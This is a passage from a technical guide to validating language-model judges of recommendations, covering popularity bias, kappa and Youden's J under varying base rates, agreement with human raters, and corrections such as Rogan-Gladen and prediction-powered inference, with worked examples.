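The study defines a recommender's popularity as the average number of training ratings that its recommended items have. Ranking the recommenders by popularity and by effectiveness gives two rankings, and Kendall's tau between them shows how strongly the evaluation rewards popular choices. The measure of interest is the change in that tau:

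change = tau(popularity, effectiveness with gaps filled) − tau(popularity, effectiveness with human ratings only)

A negative value means the judge's labels weakened the link between popularity and success. Otero and Parapar measured effectiveness with NDCG and *average precision* (AP), which averages the precision at each relevant item's position in the list.

| What the judge received | Films, AP | Films, NDCG | Books, AP | Books, NDCG |
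|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | -0.15 | -0.14 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| Raw history | +0.04 | -0.09 | -0.06 | +0.08 |
| Both | -0.21 | -0.20 | -0.02 | +0.06 |

For films, the profile and history together weakened the link most. Results were similar when the judge's ratings also replaced the human ones. For books, the link became stronger when measured by NDCG and hardly changed when measured by AP. Otero and Parapar had expected no improvement for books, because that collection contains only popular titles, so every yes the judge adds is further evidence for a popular book.

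Tau changes in steps whose size depends on the number of recommenders ranked, and the published values fit 21 recommenders for films and 19 for books, not 31. If those counts are right, the fall of 0.21 for films means that a net 22 of 210 pairs of recommenders went from matching the popularity order to contradicting it. The rise of 0.18 for books means that a net 15 of 171 pairs went from contradicting that order to matching it.

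The raw history gave the most accurate individual ratings, but it weakened the link less for films and, measured by AP, slightly strengthened it. Otero and Parapar blame the famous titles in a raw history, but these can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with both contained the same titles and produced the largest fall. A developer therefore can't rely on the smallest rating error to find the prompt least tied to popularity.

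A weaker link with popularity does not necessarily mean a more accurate evaluation, because many users do like popular films and a judge that answered partly at random would also weaken the link. Filling the gaps for films noticeably changed the ranking of recommenders, which had a tau of 0.77 to 0.82 with the ranking from human ratings alone. The study had no complete set of user answers to show which ranking was better. The direction of the change is at least consistent with the MovieLens users' own assessments, which also ranked the list of most-rated films lower than the hold-out test did.

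Penha and colleagues found similar evidence at Spotify, where they compared two podcast recommenders, one of which corrected for popularity. The corrected version scored lower on logged behaviour (0.295 against 0.512), but the judge scored it higher (0.890 against 0.734). Twenty employees also compared the recommendations and preferred the corrected version more often (52% to 29%). Their preference agrees with the judge's scores, though twenty people are too few to be conclusive.

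Penha and colleagues warn that including a film's average rating or number of ratings in the prompt may reintroduce popularity bias. When they gave GPT-5 only film titles, it put pairs of films in the same order as the user 54.8% of the time. Adding the number of ratings raised this to 56.1%, while adding the average rating lowered it to 54.0%. Leaving both out seems prudent, even if agreement falls by about a point.

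A developer can test how much a rating count affects the judge by changing it from 300 to 300,000 and keeping everything else about the item fixed. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* uses this design, varying only the signs of a paper's authority. Hiding the count still leaves a famous title visible, and hiding the title too would prevent the judge from using helpful knowledge about the item. The developer should therefore also measure sensitivity and specificity separately for popular and obscure items.

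### Users for whom the judge works less well

An average over all users can hide a group for whom the judge makes many more mistakes. Penha and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with users more often when it received more of their history, so its verdicts are probably less reliable for new users. Adding a film's language to its title raised agreement from 54.8% to 57.3%, more than any other single detail did. Without the language, a judge may do worse for viewers who mainly watch films in one or two languages.

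No one seems to have published measurements of how a recommendation judge's sensitivity and specificity vary with the user's language, country or age. The MovieLens assessments can't easily fill this gap because they come from only 51 people, which Penha and colleagues consider too few to represent the variety of users.

Bias toward popular items is a particular concern for people with niche tastes, because many of the items that suit them are obscure and have little description. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.70 for everyone, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for mainstream users and 0.60 for niche users. If 60% of the recommendations are plausible in both groups, the judge approves 66% for mainstream users and 48% for niche users. The developer would wrongly conclude that the recommender serves niche users worse, when the difference comes from the judge's lower sensitivity. Unequal error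 rates can also reverse a comparison between two recommenders.

To correct this, the developer first needs reference labels from each group. Fifty plausible pairs per group, each from a different user, are enough to detect a 30-point difference in sensitivity but not a 10-point one. If the judge does worse for one group, longer histories or fuller descriptions of obscure items may help. Otherwise the developer can correct each group's score using the judge's error rates for that group, or rely on the users' answers. This is hardest for small groups, which have the fewest users to ask.

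## Agreement with human raters

Studies usually report a judge's agreement with human raters as a single number, such as accuracy or Cohen's kappa. The same judge can score high or low on either measure, depending on which pairs of users and recommendations the researchers test and how they combine several raters' answers into one reference label.

### How the base rate moves kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

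kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented set of 200 pairs, the judge's answer matches the reference label on 82% of them. The reference label is yes for 60% of the pairs, and the judge's answer is yes for 66%. If the labels and answers were independent, both would be yes for 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.396 of the pairs and both would be no for 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.136. Chance agreement is therefore 0.532, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62.

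The table keeps this judge's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.70, and changes only the share of plausible pairs.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying yes | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

When 95% of the pairs are plausible, accuracy rises to 0.89 while kappa falls to 0.34. Two raters who both say yes most of the time would agree on 83% of these pairs by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the judge achieves only 6 of the 17 percentage points still possible. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale that calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and one of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The invented judge therefore drops from substantial to fair without making any new kind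 of mistake.

Youden's J stays at 0.60 throughout. Sensitivity depends only on the plausible pairs and specificity only on the implausible ones, so adding more plausible pairs of the same kind changes neither. With *b* for the base rate and *y* for the judge's share of yes verdicts, kappa works out as J multiplied by a factor that depends on the mix:

kappa = J × 2b(1 − b) / [b(1 − y) + (1 − b)y]

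J has limits too. It stays constant only if the judge's error rates do, and a better recommender's mistakes may be closer to plausible and so harder to reject. It also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit the developer. Estimates of J can also be imprecise when few pairs are implausible. At a 95% base rate, a sample of 200 pairs contains only ten implausible ones, and if the judge rejects seven of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

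Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend another measure for lopsided labels, Gwet's AC2, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement. They compared models with human raters on legal search results and answers at Bloomberg, using a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.35 but an AC2 of 0.78 on the same ratings. Much of that gap probably arises because this kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, while AC2 gives partial credit. AC2 has a serious drawback for yes-or-no verdicts. At a 95% base rate, a program that always said yes would get an AC2 of 0.95, higher than the invented judge's 0.87, even though the program's J would be 0.

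### A Taobao judge with 87% accuracy

*RecGPT* is a recommender on the shopping site Taobao, built on language models. One of its models predicts *item tags*, short descriptions of products that a user may be looking for, and a judge decides whether each prediction is acceptable. According to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), an untrained Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.874, a precision of 0.931 and a recall of 0.920 when compared with human experts' judgments of the tags.

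The report does not state the base rate, but it follows from these three figures if precision and recall describe the yes class. In that case recall is the judge's sensitivity. The derivation, which is not in the report, expresses both kinds of error as shares of all cases:

- wrongful noes: (1 − 0.920) × b = 0.080b
- wrongful yeses: 0.920b × (1 − 0.931) / 0.931 = 0.068b
- all errors: 0.148b = 1 − 0.874 = 0.126, so b is about 0.85

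About 85% of the tags were therefore acceptable, so a program that approved every tag would have been about 85% accurate, only two or three points below the judge.

The same calculation can be applied to a version of the judge that the RecGPT team fine-tuned on human judgments, and to a task in which the judge checked the interests a model had inferred about each user. In the table, accuracy and sensitivity come from the report, and the other columns are calculated from its unrounded figures.

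| Task and judge | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying yes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item tags, untrained | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Item tags, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| User interests, untrained | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| User interests, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Within each task, the two judges' figures imply almost the same base rate, as they should if both judges saw the same cases. This supports the assumption that the figures describe the yes class. If they described the no class instead, 85% of the tags would have been unacceptable, but J would not change, because it is symmetric in the two classes.

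Accuracy understates the benefit of training here. On item tags, accuracy rose by less than six points, while specificity rose from 0.62 to 0.84. Accuracy also doesn't show how poor the untrained judge of user interests was at rejecting bad matches. It approved 88% of the interests that experts rejected. Because the raw human labels were imbalanced, judges trained on them learned to favour the more common answer, so the team added rare cases from earlier rounds of labelling and removed some of the common ones.

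The match of 75% that Fabbri and colleagues reported at Spotify is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Amazon's study of shopping lists

*SAER* (Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that rates whole lists of ten beauty and personal-care products at Amazon. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received six months of a customer's purchases and their recent searches, clicks and browsing. It rated each list *good* (at least seven relevant items, varied and free of problems), *partial* (four to six relevant items, or minor problems) or *poor*. Five examples in the prompt showed what to look for, including faults specific to shopping, such as suggesting a refill long before the customer needs one.

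Two recommenders each made one list for each of 200 customers. The *co-occurrence* recommender suggests products that other customers often buy together, and the *embedding* recommender suggests products with similar descriptions. Two experienced recommender developers rated the same 400 lists using the judge's guidelines. The remaining lists in the table below were rated partial.

| Recommender and rating | Judge | Annotator A | Annotator B |
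|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence, good | 12.5% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Co-occurrence, poor | 5.5% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Embedding, good | 1.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Embedding, poor | 10.5% | 17.5% | 18.0% |

The annotators gave the same rating to 70% of the lists, with a *weighted kappa* of 0.38. This measure counts a disagreement between good and poor four times as much as one between neighbouring ratings. Liu and colleagues merged the two sets of ratings, using the harsher one when the annotators differed. The judge matched the merged rating on 82% of the lists, with a weighted kappa of 0.58.

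The two annotators differed on 30% of the lists, mostly about *which* lists were good or poor. Liu and colleagues attribute the low agreement to A being stricter, but strictness can explain only a small part of it, because both gave nearly the same share of poor ratings and B gave only about four percentage points more good ones. A program that rated every list partial would have matched A on 75% of the lists and B on 71%, about as often as A and B matched each other.

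The judge also compared the two lists made for each customer, once in each order. It gave the same verdict both times in 88% of cases, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The annotators agreed on only 44.5% of these comparisons, with a weighted kappa of 0.13. Liu and colleagues recorded a tie when the annotators disagreed, which made 58% of the merged labels ties, although both annotators had called a tie in only 2.5% of cases. The judge matched the merged label 49% of the time, less often than always answering "tie" would have. The 84 comparisons in which both annotators chose the same winner are a more useful test, and the judge chose that winner in 82% of them.

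In another test, the judge had to tell a customer's own list from one made for somebody else. It chose the right list in 91 of 100 cases, while the annotators did so in 78 and 73. When the prompt gave only the purchase history and asked which list was better, the judge scored 74, so its lead over the annotators depended on the prompt. A high score is good evidence that the judge uses the customer's record, but weaker evidence that it recognises a good list, because a recommender had built the right list from that same record, and matching products to past purchases may be enough to find it.

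Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased toward lists of similar items, since it rated fewer embedding lists poor than people did. However, its share of poor ratings was about seven points lower than people's for both recommenders, and it also rated fewer embedding lists good. A general tendency to give the middle rating fits these figures at least as well.

Amazon also ran one A/B test of the two recommenders, with more than ten million impressions over four weeks. The co-occurrence recommender had a click-through rate of 0.619%, against 0.523% for the other. The annotators and the judge had also preferred the co-occurrence recommender, with the judge choosing it in 51.5% of comparisons and the other in 33.0%. With only two recommenders, a random guess would have picked the winner half the time, and Liu and colleagues caution that a single experiment cannot establish that the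 judge predicts clicks. Agreement on individual ratings also differs from agreement on which recommender is better, and Otero measures the two separately.

### Why 0.58 against 0.38 is not a like-for-like comparison

The weighted kappa was 0.38 between two people and 0.58 between the judge and a label made from both people's ratings. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the judge captures human consensus more reliably than individual experts do, but the two values measure agreement with different things.

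The merged label always equals at least one annotator's rating. The annotators therefore matched it on 85% of the lists on average, because they agreed on 70% and each matched it, on average, on half of the other 30%. This is higher than the judge's 82%, but the comparison favours the annotators because their own ratings helped to make the label. A fair test would calculate the judge's kappa with A and with B separately, then compare the average with the kappa of 0.38 between the two annotators. Liu and colleagues do not report the judge's kappa with each annotator.

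Taking the harsher of the two ratings also makes the merged label stricter than either person. The published shares imply that this label was "poor" for at least 17% of the lists, while the judge rated 8% poor. The judge was more lenient than the label in at least half of the cases where they disagreed.

Even comparing a judge with an ordinary majority vote can make it look better than the individual raters. Suppose three raters are each right on 80% of a set with equal numbers of plausible and implausible pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.36. Their majority vote is right on 90%, because one person's mistake is usually outvoted. A judge that is also right on 80%, with independent mistakes, matches the majority on 74%, for a kappa of 0.48, which is higher than the raters' 0.36 although the judge is no more accurate than each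 of them.

Papers often compare a judge's agreement with the human consensus to the agreement between pairs of individual raters, although the two measures aren't equivalent. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) does this with average correlations between raters, and calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for a judge. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* reports that GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.591 with the majority of its human experts, which it describes as 82% of the human ceiling, an average kappa of 0.724 between pairs of experts. GPT-5.5 would probably have scored lower against individual experts.

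Agreement between raters isn't a true upper limit on a judge's agreement with them either. In the invented example, two raters match each other on 68% of the pairs, but a perfect judge would match each rater on 80%.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer baseline. It measures how well each human rater's scores agree with the median of the other raters' scores, then compares that with how well the judge's scores agree with the median of all the raters. The data are human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, code readability and *commit messages* (the notes programmers attach to their changes).

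He and colleagues also sort the items by how much the raters agreed. The table covers 400 commit messages, which six people and GPT-4 scored from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for a change. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that subtracts chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

| Messages | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others' median | GPT-4 with the median |
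|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All six scores identical (85) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Scores within one point (115) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Scores further apart (200) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 scores 0.63, compared with 0.40 for people. Its lead shrinks to 0.06 against the held-out rater, which could be due to chance.

Sorting items by how much raters disagreed also distorts the comparison. Those raters must agree poorly on items selected for their disagreement, so anyone whose ratings weren't used to select them looks good by comparison. A study by He and colleagues showed this with three people's ratings of how completely code summaries covered the code. On disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out rater by 0.43 for both Java and Python. The researchers then had one person play the judge and used the other two people's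 disagreement to pick the disputed summaries. The human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

The perfect human score on undisputed messages is also artificial, because the held-out rater helped decide which messages were undisputed. When only the other five raters decided, the held-out rater's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.76, though GPT-4 still scored significantly lower.

Over all items, the best judge from each of the original studies scored below the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, though the gap was small for some criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median more closely than the older judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. He and colleagues reused the prompts from the original studies, which may have lowered the newer models' scores.

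For developers who need a single number, they propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. For each item it uses the average distance between two human raters (C), between the judge and a rater (D), and between a random scorer and a rater (R). Each item's weight, w, is R − C, or 0 if that is negative:

score = sum of w × (R − D) / sum of w × (R − C)

A random scorer gets 0, and a judge as close to the raters as they are to one another gets 1. But when three raters give yes-or-no labels and split on a pair, their average distance from one another is 2/3, and a random scorer's distance from them is never larger. Every such pair therefore has a weight of 0, and the score would cover only the pairs on which the raters are unanimous.

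For recommendations, it makes sense to measure sensitivity and specificity on the pairs where raters were unanimous and to report the split pairs separately. On the split pairs, the developer can compare the judge's share of yes verdicts with the raters' share. If half of the raters' answers are yes but the judge outputs yes for 90% of the pairs, it is lenient on borderline cases, even if no single verdict is clearly wrong. Dropping the split pairs would hide this, which matters because good recommenders may differ mainly in their borderline items.

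### Pairs with more than one acceptable answer

Two raters may disagree about the Icelandic drama because one is sure that it fits and the other is sure that it doesn't. They may also disagree because both think either answer is reasonable, but the form requires them to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this *forced choice* from a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

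Suppose 60 of 100 raters say yes to a pair and 40 say no. A judge that says no contradicts 60 of them if each rater would accept only the answer they gave, but contradicts none if all 100 would accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if the raters never make mistakes.

Relying on agreement with human raters can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge, because people and models may answer borderline cases differently. In a hypothetical set of 200 user-recommendation pairs, either answer is acceptable for 50. People tend to say yes to those 50, while a careful judge says no. The careful judge's measured agreement drops by up to 25 percentage points, although none of those answers is a mistake. A careless judge that tends to say yes, as people do, loses no agreement on these pairs, so it may score higher overall.

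The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

The simplest remedy is to give human raters a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges chosen using one rating per item with this option were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without it. Raters may also pick "maybe" to avoid a hard decision. Liu and colleagues note that people often give neutral answers when a comparison is demanding, so the instructions should reserve "maybe" for pairs where there are real reasons for both yes and no.

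The developer can count either verdict on a "maybe" pair as correct when measuring the judge's errors. The developer decides separately whether such a pair counts as a good recommendation when scoring a recommender, based on how much a borderline item is worth to the service.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether the judge could replace one of the people a developer already pays to label pairs. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

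The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both. With three raters and yes-or-no labels, one can beat the other on an item only if the judge and the omitted rater differ while the other two raters agree.

Suppose that on 100 pairs, the other two raters side with the judge 8 times and with the excluded rater 12 times, and the remaining 80 pairs are ties. The judge is at least as good as the excluded rater on 88 pairs, and the rater is at least as good as the judge on 92. Because people cost more than a model, the test subtracts an allowance from the rater's share. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge wins by 0.88 to 0.77, a statistically significant difference, although it agreed with the other raters less often than the excluded rater did. The judge passes if it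 wins in this way against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, with the allowance largely determining what counts as good enough.

An unbalanced base rate also affects this test. If 95% of pairs are plausible and three raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, a program that always answers yes beats a rater on about 8% of the pairs and loses on 4%. With the same allowance, it would usually pass the test on 100 pairs. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which a recommendation judge will often need, and another for comparing the judge with a single expert.

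On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting methods. This summary is optimistic because each dataset had up to 24 combinations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. *BenGER* (2026) applied the test to a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which graded solutions to German legal problems. Compared with a single expert, the model passed when grading solutions written by people but failed when grading those written by language models. Similarly, a recommendation judge that passes with one recommender's items may fail with those of a new recommender.

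Han and colleagues used kappa instead. They had three people and 54 models check 1,994 answers against official ones. For each model, they averaged its kappa with each person separately, which avoids the mismatch in the Amazon study. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.801. A model counted as human-like if its average was within one standard deviation of the average between people. Twenty-three models met this standard and also had scores that correlated strongly with the human average. Another four agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

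However, that standard deviation comes from only three values, one for each pair of people. If the three values happen to be almost equal, hardly any judge can pass, and if they vary widely, passing is easy. The task also had official answers, which made it far more clear-cut than judging somebody's taste.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) estimates how many human raters a language-model judge is equivalent to. GPT-5's ratings followed the average of all participants about as closely as the mean of two randomly chosen participants did, and more closely than the ratings of 29 of the 36 individuals did. Adding people to the panel improved the match considerably, while adding more language models helped only a little, perhaps because the models made similar mistakes. This measure doesn't set a threshold for an acceptable judge, but it helps with budgeting for raters. If three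 people currently label each pair, replacing them with one such judge would make the labels follow the average less closely.

### When the user is the standard

All of these tests treat raters as interchangeable, which is reasonable when outsiders label taste fit but not when the standard is the user's own answer. In that case, the useful human baseline is another person who tries to predict the user's answer. *Comparing Human and LLM Ratings of Music-Recommendation Quality with User Context* used this design. People requested playlists, rated the results and listed the music they liked and disliked. The researchers compared a model's ratings with those of other participants who did the same task. In the film study by Lu and colleagues, outsiders matched the user's yes or no on 62% of the films, so a judge that matched 65% on those films would do at least as well as the outsiders, even though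 65% sounds poor.

Users sometimes answer the same question differently. If a user who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 85% of the time, and the slips were random, a perfect judge would match a single answer only about 92% of the time. Repeating a few survey questions is an easy way to estimate this limit.

Doh, Sguerra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Evaluating System Responses in Conversational Music Recommendation*, studied systems that recommend music in conversation. They took 20 conversations and had four language models write the system's reply. Twenty music experts gave 400 ratings of how well the replies suited the listener and how well they explained the recommendation. The language-model judges' ratings correlated moderately and positively with the experts' ratings, and the judges did better than every automatic measure that compares a reply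 with a reference text.

The experts were not the listeners, so the study measures agreement about how well a reply seems to fit. Doh and colleagues also chose models of different sizes to get replies of varying quality. This makes agreement easier, because weak replies are easy to distinguish from strong ones. A developer who compares two versions of the same recommender will usually see much smaller differences in quality.

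## Correcting the share of yes verdicts

A developer who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true share of plausible recommendations from the judge's share of yes verdicts.

### From the true share to the yes share and back

The judge says yes to some plausible pairs, correctly, and to some implausible ones, by mistake. The expected yes share is the sum of the two:

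yes share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Suppose 40% of a new recommender's items are plausible. The judge correctly accepts 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of all pairs and wrongly accepts 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%, so the yes share is 54%. Solving the equation for the true share gives

true share = (yes share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

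and (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 recovers the 40%. This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

This judge would approve 30% of a list with no plausible items and 90% of a list with only plausible items. The raw yes share is therefore too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. In general, the crossover is at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The raw share also understates differences between recommenders. If two true shares differ by 10 points and the judge has the same error rates on both recommenders, the yes shares differ by only 6 points, because J is 0.60.

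### How uncertain the corrected share is

The yes share, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a 95% confidence interval that allows for all three. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it is

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(a + b + c) / J

- a = y(1 − y) / n, where y is the yes share among n pairs without labels
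- b = (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀, where t is the corrected share and m₀ is the number of labelled implausible pairs
- c = t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁, where m₁ is the number of labelled plausible pairs

The term *a* is the uncertainty in the yes share, *b* the uncertainty in specificity and *c* the uncertainty in sensitivity. Dividing by J widens the interval for a weak judge. The full version adds a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts to each count and shifts the centre slightly, which makes the interval more accurate when there are few labels.

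Suppose the developer measured the judge's error rates on the earlier 200 labelled pairs, 120 plausible and 80 implausible, and the judge then approved 54% of 2,000 new pairs. The corrected estimate is 40%, and the full formula gives an interval from 28% to 50%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most of the new pairs are implausible and the developer had only 80 implausible pairs to estimate it from.

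Judging more unlabelled pairs shrinks only *a*. With an unlimited number, the interval would narrow from 23 points to 22. More verdicts make the estimate of the judge's approval rate (54%) more precise, but they don't help estimate how many of those approvals are wrong. A yes share of 54% fits a true share of 40% if specificity is 0.70, 31% if it is 0.62, and 47% if it is 0.78. Eighty labels are too few to rule out a specificity of 0.62 or 0.78.

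Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with these error rates, using 1,000 unlabelled pairs and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true shares, the interval contained the true share close to 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw yes share almost never contained it, except at a few true shares where the raw share was about right.

The formula treats pairs as independent, which is wrong when a developer judges twenty items for each user, because one faulty profile can spoil all twenty verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when it used the correction to estimate how often reviews of the same paper overlap. It recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of single pairs. A recommender's developer can draw whole users in the same way, for both the labelled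 and the unlabelled pairs.

### How to divide the labels

Specificity contributed most of the uncertainty in the example, so labels for implausible pairs were worth more than labels for plausible ones. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best division:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ [(1 − y) / y] × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The rule assigns more labels to implausible pairs when the judge approves few of the new items, or when it wrongly accepts more often than it wrongly rejects. With a yes share of 54%, the ratio of implausible to plausible pairs is 0.85 × √3, or about 1.48, so 200 labels should cover about 119 implausible pairs and 81 plausible ones. This reduces the margin of error from about 11 points to 10. The rule assumes both error rates are small. Minimising the variance directly for this judge gives 139 implausible pairs and 61 plausible ones, but the margin barely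 changes.

Since the error rates are unknown, Lee and colleagues begin with a small pilot, for example ten labels of each type, and use the results to divide the remaining labels between the two types. In recommendation, the developer can't select 119 implausible pairs to label, because nobody knows a pair's type until someone has labelled it. Adding items from a weak recommender would supply more implausible pairs, but if these are easier to reject than the new recommender's mistakes, the measured specificity will be too high.

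If the labelled pairs come from the same list that the developer wants to score, the developer can more simply ignore the judge and count the plausible pairs among the labels. With 200 labels and a true share of 40%, that count has a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than the count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited verdicts. When both are 0.90, the correction does better for true shares between 17% and 83%.

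None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers. For most current judges of taste, the correction is therefore useful mainly when the developer wants to reuse labels from an earlier list.

### Corrected shares below 0% or above 100%

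The formula gives a negative corrected share when the yes share is below 1 minus specificity, and a corrected share above 100% when the yes share is above sensitivity. For the invented judge, those limits are 30% and 90%.

A corrected share can fall below zero when the labelled sample has too few examples of one type. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether films, toys and businesses recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. The labelled sample for MovieLens had only three titles missing from the catalogue, and after correction, the estimated share of missing titles was below zero for three of the four recommenders.

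A small sample can't explain every corrected value above 100%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to judges that compare two answers, and 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. For 28 of those 30, the entire confidence interval was above 100%. It is more likely that the error rates used in the correction did not apply to the cases being corrected than that these results arose by chance.

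The correction also fails when a judge never gives the verdict of interest. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge meant to flag defects in an AI agent's conversations flagged none in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then returns zero or less, however many defects there are.

Lee and colleagues' code sets corrected shares below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%. That is reasonable for a published figure, but the developer should also keep the original value, because an impossible share suggests that the error rates may be wrong.

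### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which pairs were labelled. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined this approach, called *prediction-powered inference*. For a share, the estimate is

estimate = plausible share among labelled pairs + λ × (yes share among unlabelled pairs − yes share among labelled pairs)

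Suppose people label 200 pairs from the new recommender and find 84 plausible, or 42%. The judge approves 55.5% of these pairs but 54% of 2,000 others from the same recommender. The labelled pairs were apparently slightly better than usual, so the estimate of the recommender's share of plausible pairs should be a little below 42%.

The number λ (lambda) sets how far to adjust. At 0 the method ignores the judge, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference, known as PPI. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance:

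λ = covariance of label and verdict / [(1 + labelled pairs / unlabelled pairs) × variance of the verdicts]

Labels and verdicts count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the judge approved 76 of the 84 plausible pairs, the covariance is 76/200 − 0.42 × 0.555, or 0.147. The variance is 0.248 and the factor in round brackets is 1.1, so λ is about 0.54. The estimate is 0.42 + 0.54 × (0.54 − 0.555), or 41.2%.

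Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ is more precise than PPI, and PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. The table uses their variance formulas, assuming 200 labels, unlimited verdicts, a true yes share of 50% and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity. The labels alone would give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points.

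| Youden's J | Rogan-Gladen margin | PPI++ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±5.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| 0.6 | ±9.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| 0.4 | ±15.9 points | ±6.4 points |
| 0.2 | ±33.9 points | ±6.8 points |

J is therefore worth checking before correcting anything. The Spotify judge, with a J of about 0.29, would have a Rogan-Gladen margin of about 23 points under these conditions. A low J hurts PPI++ less because λ shrinks along with J, so with a poor judge the estimate is roughly what the labels alone would have given. The gain from a good judge is also limited. At a J of 0.6, unlimited verdicts help about as much as 110 extra labels.

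*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that without the adjustable λ, the method can do worse than using the labels alone. If roughly half the labels and half the verdicts are yes, this happens when J is below about 0.5, according to the paper's condition.

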